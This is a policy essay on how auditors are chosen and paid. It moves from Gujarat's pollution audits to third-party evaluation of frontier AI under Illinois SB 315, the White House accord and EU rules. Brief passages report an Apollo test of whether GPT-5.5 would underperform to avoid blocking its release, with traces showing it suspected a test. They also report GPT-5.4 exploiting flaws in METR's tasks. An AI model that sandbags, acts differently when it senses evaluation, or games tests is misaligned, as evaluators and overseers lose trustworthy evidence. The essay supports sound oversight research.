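The rule requiring plants to change auditors every three years evidently did not keep auditors honest, since it was already in force when they were falsely reporting 29% of readings as compliant. A plant could still replace one lenient auditor with another.

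### The version that Gujarat adopted

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, had to agree to any changes. The new system began in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. ATIRA, one of the state's auditors, confirms on its website that the regulator assigns its clients and sets its charges. Plants still pay for their audits but no longer choose the auditor, much as issuers would have paid for ratings without choosing the agency under the rating board that the US Senate approved in 2010.

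J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced backchecks of auditors' work, but 3ie found in 2019 that officials were still only reviewing the auditors' reports. Reading a report is a poor way to detect invented numbers that look plausible. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the practicable suggestions and left the others for later.

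The 80% fall in false reports may not apply to the statewide scheme, because the scheme lacks backchecks, one of the main parts of the package. Random assignment should still have removed the reward for leniency, but a plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose, and without backchecks the auditor runs little risk.

Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but had not adopted them by 2019, and neither state had outside auditors to reassign. In August 2025, India issued national rules for environmental audits (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules require random assignment, although another clause still refers to audits that a company assigns. They also bar auditors from having other contracts with the company they audit, which would have disqualified TÜV SÜD at Brumadinho. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India's *External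 auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that can arise from how auditors are paid.

### Do the findings hold elsewhere?

The Gujarat experiment ran for two years in two industrial regions and covered mostly textile plants. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man, since it was unsurprising that independent auditors did better than auditors picked by the plants. He added that randomly assigned audits were already common for small public works in some Indian states. His objection is a fair reason not to expect an 80% improvement in a system that already works tolerably well. But Gujarat did use the old system, and device certifiers and rating agencies work under much the same arrangement.

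Other research addresses single parts of the package. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. This supports their view that better pay must be combined with checks.

The New York results on competition agree with Becker and Milbourn's finding that credit ratings became less accurate where Fitch gained market share. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that competition need not have this effect. Markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if the firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. Neither condition seems likely to help with emissions tests, because every driver wants the same result and few mechanics probably feel strongly about passing a slightly dirty car.

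Regulators can sometimes do without the auditor's reading. Factories in Surat now have devices that continuously send readings of their particulate emissions to the regulator. J-PAL reports that in a later trial there, plants that had to trade pollution permits cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with plants under ordinary regulation. Both groups had the devices, so the trial does not show how much accurate monitoring contributed.

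### What makes a task suitable for backchecks

A backcheck works best on a measurable quantity. Two technicians who follow the same procedure should get similar results when they measure the concentration of particulates in a chimney. But two honest analysts can disagree widely about the risk of a CDO, so a different second opinion would not show that the first was biased. A backcheck also checks the measurement, not the pass mark, so it would have done little about the low minimum that TÜV SÜD accepted at Brumadinho.

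The second reading also has to be cheap and has to happen before the thing being measured changes much. If repeating a visit costs as much as the original, checking a fifth of the visits adds about 20% to the cost of measurement. That is affordable for a visit by a few technicians, but much less so for an assessment that takes specialists months.

Backchecks also need many similar sites, because honest readings taken ten days apart will differ. If the gap between two honest readings has a standard deviation of 1, detecting an auditor who understates pollution by 0.3 on average takes roughly (2 ÷ 0.3)², or 44, comparisons. Duflo and colleagues found a bias of about this size under the ordinary system. In Gujarat, a team auditing 15 plants three times a year for seven pollutants would take 315 readings a year, and checking a fifth of them would give 63 comparisons. More than 44 would be needed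 in practice, because readings from the same plant tend to have similar errors, but a regulator could still identify a lenient auditor within a year or two. An engineer who certifies one dam twice a year would provide only two comparisons a year, too few to detect a bias of this size.

Vehicle tests meet all these conditions. A regulator can also improve on a backcheck by sending in a car with a known fault, as the reporters did with their fictitious hip implant. Bennett and colleagues report that a covert programme in Salt Lake City in 2001 found nearly 10% of garages openly testing a different car from the one brought in. New York made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of garages in 2010. These checks, along with complaints from drivers, led it to revoke or suspend 175 licences.

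PIP's implants would have been suitable too, because the company made thousands of them to a single design and a laboratory could have compared the gel in a few with the approved gel. The laboratory would have had to be one that PIP neither chose nor paid. Duflo and colleagues warn that in a permanent scheme even independent backcheckers might begin to collude with the auditors.

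## How AI evaluators are chosen and paid today

No regulator assigns evaluators to AI developers the way Gujarat now assigns auditors to factories. In late 2026, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, still largely decide whether outsiders will test a model, whom to invite and what to show them. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but most outside evaluation today is voluntary. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. He complains in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that the companies "kind of write their own rules".

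Unlike PIP and Vale, a developer that dislikes a strict evaluator can therefore usually release its model without any evaluator's certificate. This makes it easier for the developer to walk away, but also gives it less reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

### Who the evaluators are

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier models. Most of the private organisations are small nonprofits that specialise in one kind of risk.

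| Evaluator | Type | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Whether developers could lose control of AI agents |
| Apollo Research | Nonprofit (as of January 2026) | Deception by models |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological risks |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Tests that look inside a model |
| Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs | Company | Cybersecurity |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Several risks, including cyber and biological ones |
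| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government | Cyber and biological capabilities, among others |

When Brundage and colleagues wrote, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. The British institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Other firms, such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, mainly test whether users can get around a model's safeguards.

Evaluators usually test a model shortly before its release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs early and near-final versions of its o3 model, and gave the American and British institutes early access too. Evaluators also review a developer's own work. Few outsiders had the computing equipment to repeat OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, so OpenAI asked evaluators to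 criticise its methods instead.

METR has been moving from assessing single models to assessing whole companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer periodically and combine the results into a public report on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since answered a detailed METR questionnaire about their internal use of AI.

Governments coordinate some of their testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU. In July 2026 the network published guidance for private evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. Membership doesn't guarantee the means to test a model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each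 one also ran the models. Kenya wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for the latest exercise, but there is no record of it running a model.

### Who pays

METR says that donations pay for nearly all its work and that a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. METR's founder described a looser rule in an earlier post among *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, writing that METR would accept gifts from individual employees, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half its funding.

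Brundage and colleagues describe the field as funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. The company Irregular raised $80 million from investors in 2025, so it presumably needs paying customers, and there are few frontier developers to sell to.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models. Some decline on principle, but OpenAI doesn't say which, so readers of the announcement can't tell whose work the company paid for.

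OpenAI adds that no payment depends on the results. This is better than the arrangement for mortgage securities before 2008, when an issuer usually paid a rating agency only if it used the agency's rating. But a fixed fee for evaluating one model doesn't prevent the results from affecting who gets the contract for the next. A flat fee for certifying the Brumadinho dam would have had the same weakness.

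Donations avoid that problem, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support the field. Many donors who fund research on catastrophic risks from AI are also already worried about those risks, so an evaluator that depends on them might hesitate to publish a string of reassuring results. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. Any such bias would at least run in the opposite direction from the bias created by developer funding.

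### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer's consent to see a model before release. It often needs approval to publish what it learned, and it depends on the developer to invite it back for the next model. METR is careful about money, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies it evaluates. Its founder wrote in the same post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example.

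Adan and colleagues judge whether an evaluator controls a resource by asking whether the provider could withdraw it at its own discretion. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but a developer's credits as only partly under its control. By that test, METR controls its budget but does not fully control its supply of models to study. An older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, lists companies' willingness to grant access among the factors that would determine how far METR expanded its evaluations.

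Access can also change what an evaluator finds. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI had also let Apollo read its reasoning traces, the record of its intermediate thinking. In 52% of these tests, the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison runs. An honest evaluator who saw only the answers would have written a more reassuring report.

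Test results also depend on how much computing the evaluator can use. When the British institute raised the limit for one of its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator that relies on free usage may have to stop testing when its allowance runs out, so a developer that wanted a model to look less dangerous could grant a smaller allowance.

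Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days. They also report that evaluators face low limits on how fast they can query a model, and that some developers update the model halfway through the tests. Most of this probably comes from the rush to release rather than from a wish to avoid scrutiny, but the effect on the evaluation is the same either way.

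OpenAI also has some influence over methods. It advises evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from its models, and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least one baseline using Codex, its own coding agent. This is technically sound, since a clumsy setup makes a model look weaker than it is. A lenient result is also harder to identify here than with a dam or a bond, because a developer wants a high score on a test of useful skill and a low one on a test of dangerous skill, and many tests of AI agents measure both at once. OpenAI might have welcomed either of METR's estimates for GPT-5.4, for example. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The figure fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

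An evaluator's incentive to cater to a developer depends on access as well as fees. If one developer cut METR off, METR would lose no fees, so its income would not fall directly. But its donors pay for evidence about the most advanced systems, and a few companies hold much of that evidence. METR's reputation probably protects it from this pressure, because a nonprofit whose only product is credible findings would have little left to offer donors if it were caught softening one.

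### Confidential contracts

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside evaluation as of December 2025. Participation was voluntary, and a few developers accounted for most of it. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators. Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently, and the researchers knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release. Developers and evaluators almost always negotiated a separate confidential contract for each job, covering what the evaluator could examine and publish. Regulators and the public rarely saw the terms.

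Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors, and it was usually unclear whether the assessors were free to identify themselves. System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, often did not explain how the outside tests worked.

The survey's many authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, and they relied on their own experience where there was nothing published to cite. They are well informed about contracts that outsiders cannot read, but they also work in a field that would grow if developers had to submit to more evaluation. Their description of the contracts is convincing mainly because OpenAI's own excerpts match it.

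OpenAI published those excerpts in November 2025. One clause lets an assessor use its work for non-commercial research and publication if it first submits the text to OpenAI and gets written approval. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause as published doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself.

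Another, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish results from the generally available version of an OpenAI model without asking permission. An evaluator under that contract could wait for the release, repeat its tests and publish, which protects against a result being suppressed permanently. But the results would come too late for anyone who wanted them before the release, and the repeated tests would not cover a version with its safeguards removed, which some evaluators get to test but the public never does.

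OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the terms. METR, Apollo and Irregular have released reports on its models after this kind of review, but outsiders can't see whether or how the published versions differ from the drafts.

### FrontierMath

The FrontierMath dispute of winter 2024–25 shows that a confidential contract can hide who paid for a benchmark, even when the assessor has reported the scores properly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released this set of very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known who was paying.

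Epoch's managers said their contract had prevented them from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that they should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems as a check.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of only about 10%, an unfavorable result for OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using more powerful software around the model, more computing or a different selection of problems. The harm came from the late disclosure of the funding. For six weeks readers took FrontierMath for an independent benchmark and had no reason to ask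 about access, as they did once they learned who had funded it.

### The AEF-1 standard

Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally should be able to examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how the results are presented, and be open about its methods.

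These conditions address many of the complaints in the survey by Brundage and colleagues. If evaluators generally refused jobs that fell short, a developer could not get a favourable report by allowing only three days and little computing power. But a voluntary standard binds only the evaluators who adopt it, so a developer can still hire a firm that hasn't adopted it or choose not to hire an evaluator at all.

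AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes the evaluator already has access, and ask what would let the evaluator keep it. A developer could allow an evaluation that meets every condition in the standard and then refuse any more.

### Working inside the company

Since March 2026 a few evaluators have worked inside developers' offices. In these embedded assessments, outsiders get access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees doing similar work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two assessments.

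| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One METR employee | METR and Redwood Research |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days; the plan was for two |
| Subject | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents | The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in a security incident |
| Terms | A single engagement, with a follow-up only tentatively planned | No ability to query the model involved, and no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data |

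In both cases the evaluators showed the company their findings before publishing. OpenAI cooperated by agreeing to two extra visits so that the evaluators could clear up questions and fix limitations in earlier versions of their report. The thoroughness of the report therefore depended on OpenAI agreeing to each extra visit.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with continuing access, company laptops and desks in its offices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed that month with a promise to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Within weeks, tension arose over what such evaluators could publish, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

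The AI Evaluator Forum has issued minimum conditions for embedded work too. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and accept no payment that depends on the outcome. Full editorial control is hard to reconcile with a contract like the one OpenAI published, which requires OpenAI's written approval before anything is published. Charnock and colleagues suggest a compromise that seems workable. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but not findings it disliked, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the missing material affected the conclusions.

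They also want access rights settled before work starts, including a procedure for requesting more access, and a promise not to sue evaluators who test in good faith within the agreed limits. These terms matter because an embedded evaluator uses the developer's devices, and the developer may have rules about which notes can leave the building, which could give it a good deal of control over the report.

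Charnock and colleagues warn that with one-off reviews, a company may invite evaluators mostly when it expects to do well. Continuous access would make this harder. But an evaluator who shares an office with the staff for a year may come to trust them, as PIP's auditors perhaps came to trust its managers. Charnock and colleagues propose rotating the evaluators, or having the evaluators' colleagues outside the company check the findings. Rotation is difficult for an organisation the size of METR, which has few spare experts.

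### Six clients are not enough

Accountants have long worried about auditors that depend on one large client. Under their ethics rules, an auditor's independence is commonly in question when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees, depending on the country and the kind of client. Most accounting firms can stay below that limit by finding more clients. An evaluator of frontier models would struggle to do the same because there are so few frontier developers.

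Suppose an evaluator earns all its income from fees and serves six developers equally. Each provides 16.7% of its income, which is above the looser limit of 15%. The evaluator would need seven equal clients to get below that limit and eleven to get below 10%. Real clients are not equal, and if one of the six commissions twice as much work as each of the others, it provides 2 ÷ 7, or 29%, of the evaluator's income.

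Income from other sources makes an evaluator less dependent on each client. If fees make up a share *f* of its income and *n* developers pay equal amounts, each developer accounts for *f* ÷ *n*. With six clients, each stays below 15% of income if fees are below 90%, and below 10% if fees are below 60%. An evaluator that gets half its money from donations and half from six developers depends on each developer for 8.3%. By this measure, a mixed budget is much safer than it sounds, provided the donations are large and dependable.

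An assessor can depend on a client that provides only a small share of its revenue. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001, as a warning about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. But Andersen was earning more than $8 billion a year worldwide, so Enron provided well under 1% of its revenue, within either limit. The careers of the partners who handled the account still depended on it. An evaluator with one team for each developer could have the same problem.

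Anthropic's choice of Accenture, the consulting company, raises a similar question. Kalkar and colleagues report that the two companies set up an evaluation practice together after Amodei's promise. Accenture had announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt its models, so a harsh evaluation might damage a product that another part of Accenture is paid to install. TÜV SÜD had a similar conflict at Brumadinho. The usual test, which compares the client's fees with the assessor's revenue, would miss this conflict because Anthropic's fees are almost certainly a tiny fraction of Accenture's revenue. Whether Accenture's tie is "significant" in the Forum's sense depends on figures that neither company has to publish.

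METR's access to evidence is more concentrated than its funding. Four developers answered its questionnaire, and none of them provided any of its income. If their answers were equally valuable, each developer supplied a quarter of that evidence. Donations can't reduce this dependence on each developer. A joint report may help a little, because people would notice if a company dropped out of the next one.

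### If a developer dropped an evaluator

A developer could retaliate against an evaluator over its findings without the public learning of it. Most contracts cover a single job, so the developer could decline to offer another. If its system cards don't name evaluators, readers couldn't tell that one had been dropped. Even if a name did disappear, readers couldn't tell why, because the evaluator might have been too busy or might have preferred to study something else. Small organisations with more requests than their staff can handle often have to turn work down.

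An evaluator that leaves an engagement might be unable to explain why. OpenAI's published terms make the agreement itself confidential. METR applies its confidentiality levels to its relationships with developers and to funding, as well as to the models it sees (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). It has good reasons to, since developers would not share much with an organisation that talked freely. An evaluator that wanted to be invited back, or invited by a competing developer, would also have a reason to leave quietly.

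A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that developers don't drop evaluators over their findings. If it had happened three times, and each case had a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be 0.8³, or 51%. Nobody has searched the files of AI developers and their evaluators the way police searched company files after the Brumadinho dam collapse.

Counting dismissals would also miss the cases where assessors gave in to pressure. The rating agencies seldom refused a deal, so they seldom lost a bank's business that way. An evaluator that toned down a paragraph for fear of losing access would still be on the list to evaluate the next model.

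## Laws and pledges that require AI developers to hire auditors

A law that requires audits stops developers from refusing outside review altogether, and it gives them a reason to care which auditor they hire. In 2026 Illinois adopted the first such law in the United States, and six companies made a looser pledge at the White House. Both let the company choose its own auditor.

### What an Illinois auditor has to check

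Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It resembles earlier laws in California and New York that make large developers publish safety information. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the main difference. An earlier version of New York's law, the RAISE Act, also had an audit clause, but lawmakers removed it.

The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets both conditions, whichever is later. Other parts of the law take effect a year earlier, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

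The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out its procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with this duty and some related ones, such as publishing a report on each new model, and assesses the company's internal controls. This is a narrower job than testing a model for dangerous abilities.

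The Act lists the subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. The company decides, for example, which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra precautions. It can also change its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. At Brumadinho, TÜV SÜD accepted a lower safety factor than the experts had recommended. An Illinois auditor won't need to lower the standard to approve a company, because the company sets the standard itself. Even a strict and honest auditor could therefore approve a company whose framework is weak.

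Auditors can more easily establish whether a company followed its written procedure than how dangerous its model is, so honest auditors should disagree less, and a company has less to gain by shopping among them. Words like "substantially" and "material" still leave room for judgement.

Outside testing of the models themselves remains largely up to the company. Its framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its report on a new model must summarise how much outside evaluators were involved. The Act sets no minimum for third-party involvement in either case.

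### Who may do the audit

The company hires the auditor and may pay it. No state body licenses auditors, keeps a list of acceptable ones or approves the company's choice.

An auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The Act doesn't name the standards, and none written for frontier AI has the standing of those for company accounts. A large accounting firm could probably meet the competence test by bringing in a few specialists. A nonprofit like METR has the specialists but would have to show that it can do a formal audit. METR takes no money from AI companies, but the Act would let it work unpaid.

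The Act includes two bans to protect the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make any payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. The first ban is harder to apply than the second because the Act doesn't define "financial interest". The phrase plainly covers shares, but it may not cover a consulting contract.

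Accenture has set up an evaluation practice with Anthropic and also earns money helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models. It could audit Anthropic only if "financial interest" is read narrowly. The Act requires the audit report to disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, but does not expressly require the same disclosure about the firm's other business. India's 2025 rules for environmental audits are much simpler to apply because they bar an auditor from having any other contract with the company it audits.

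Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares these audits with the ones that very large online platforms must undergo under the EU's Digital Services Act. In both cases, the company chooses and pays its auditor. But the European law has two rules that Illinois lacks. It bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and from selling it other services related to the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit.

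### Replacing an auditor

The Illinois Act does not restrict changes of auditor. A company must retain an auditor every year, but it can keep the same one indefinitely or hire a new one each year. If it dismisses an auditor, it does not have to tell the state, the public or the next auditor why.

A company must publish an audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so it cannot lawfully withhold a finished report. But it might learn from early conversations that the report will be unfavourable, end the contract before the auditor delivers it and hire another auditor. The company would still have to get an audit, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Banks could similarly drop a rating agency after seeing its preliminary view. European device makers at least have to declare an earlier refusal or withdrawal when they apply to another certifier.

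The dismissed auditor might be unable to complain, because the Act lets the company impose confidentiality requirements. The Act's whistleblower clauses protect employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and don't appear to be intended to cover outside firms. An employee of the company could still report a violation, but changing auditors isn't one.

Each report must list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature, so outsiders should at least be able to notice a change of auditor from one year to the next. This is better than current practice in model testing, where developers often don't name their evaluators.

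### Who reads the report and who checks it

The company publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and sends that copy to the state attorney general and the Illinois emergency management agency. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and justify the removal as far as those concerns allow.

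State officials may ask for access to the report, again with redactions. The Act gives them no routine right to an unredacted copy, but it exempts any they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in an investigation. The company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

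Even with redactions, the public will learn much more than patients do from a CE mark. Readers will see the auditor's methods, the kinds of information it examined and any material deviations it found, unless the company has grounds to redact them.

The Act is weaker on checking the auditor's work. It does not require a second auditor to repeat any part of an audit, and it does not assign any state body to review audit quality. From 2029 the emergency agency must report every year on safety incidents and recommend changes to the law, but it does not have to examine the audits. The agency will charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so Illinois already has a way to collect money from them, but this arrangement does not cover the audits.

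Reviewing an audit later could also be difficult in practice. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. But the company may make it read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. There are good security reasons for these restrictions, but they can leave the auditor with little to show a reviewer who asks how it reached its conclusion. The reviewer would then need the company's cooperation to see the evidence.

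The Act penalizes only developers. If a company has no audit or breaks its own framework, for example, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that approves a company carelessly or dishonestly, and it gives injured people no new right to sue. Such an auditor might be liable under other laws, but TÜV Rheinland's experience in France suggests that holding it liable could take a very long time.

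A company also has much less to gain from a lenient audit than Vale did, because Vale faced a shutdown without a positive declaration. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a bad report doesn't by itself stop the company from selling its models. The company would probably worry more about customers, investors and opponents in court reading the report on its website.

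### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six leading AI companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary, though its drafters call it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

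Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments at length. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment through internal controls, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats;
2. give an internal team the power to make sure those controls work;
3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether they work;
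4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the process and receive the reports.

The company again chooses the auditor. The clause on auditors doesn't cover payment, though the companies have since agreed to "hire" one. It also doesn't limit switching between auditors. The reports go to the board committee, and the quoted commitments don't include publishing them or sending them to the government. If a company replaced an auditor that wrote a harsh report, outsiders might never learn about the report or the replacement.

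The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Date | What each company is to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for technical controls |
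| 31 January 2027 | Put basic internal standards for those controls in place, and try to convene the board committee to check that it is keeping to the accord |

These dates are in an awkward order because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. An auditor hired in December may well help write those standards and then be asked to judge its own work. Stan also points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise just by signing a contract on 31 December.

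The auditor's task has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls suits an accounting or cybersecurity firm, whereas monitoring a model's behaviour requires the kind of technical work that METR and Apollo do. A company can choose either type of firm, so two companies' auditors may do quite different jobs.

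### Criticism from people who sell audits

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, calls this a giant loophole. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow assignment and writes a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. She adds that the firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it also helped design the controls. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins and an independent review of auditors' work.

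A similar commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. A thorough audit costs more than a superficial one, so careful firms tend to lose work when the client chooses the auditor and few outsiders can tell the difference. In Gujarat, for example, the average fee for a pollution audit had fallen well below the cost of measuring properly.

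Both critics have a commercial interest. Schellman provides accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and qualification rules would favour established firms over new ones. But anyone can check their main point against the accord's clause on auditors, which calls for an "independent" auditor without defining the word. Their remedy is less convincing, because accreditation and quality review would help remove incompetent auditors but still let the company choose among the accredited ones. The EU authorised TÜV Rheinland and every other device certifier under such a system.

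### What Congress could change

A federal law could replace some of these requirements. Proposals include the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and a bill drafted by Anthropic. The Illinois Act already allows state officials to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a developer that complies with it then counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the same extent.

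To qualify, the federal text must require independent outside audits on terms substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter. It must also match the state's rules on reporting serious incidents. The accord is unlikely to meet this test because it imposes no legal requirements. A statute could meet it and still let each developer appoint and pay its auditor, since the Illinois terms allow this. The test doesn't require rules on auditor shopping, so anyone who wants them in a federal law would have to add them.

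### The European rules

The EU has two arrangements. For the most capable general-purpose models, it relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies can use to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out.

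Companies that sign agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect society at large. This testing is closer to what METR does than to an Illinois audit. The company selects the evaluator. It doesn't need one if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched early and still failed to appoint a suitable evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days.

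The second exception is understandable in a field with only a few hundred full-time specialists, but it could be abused because the company sets the terms. If it offers little time and insists on approving every publication, the best evaluators may turn the job down. The code limits this somewhat. A company without an evaluator has to justify this to the EU's AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. If it does appoint one, it has to explain its choice and supply any available reports. The AI Office will therefore learn more about the appointment than Illinois officials will.

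The AI Act's other arrangement copies the system for medical devices. Some providers of biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces, need approval from a notified body, and under the Act they "may choose any of the notified bodies". A frontier model doesn't need this approval just for being powerful. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

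The AI Act includes some protection against shopping. A provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body, so the provider cannot choose its assessor.

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | EU Code of Practice | EU AI Act, biometric systems |
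|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Provider, except for police, immigration and asylum uses |
| Who pays? | Developer, with no fee based on results | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Provider |
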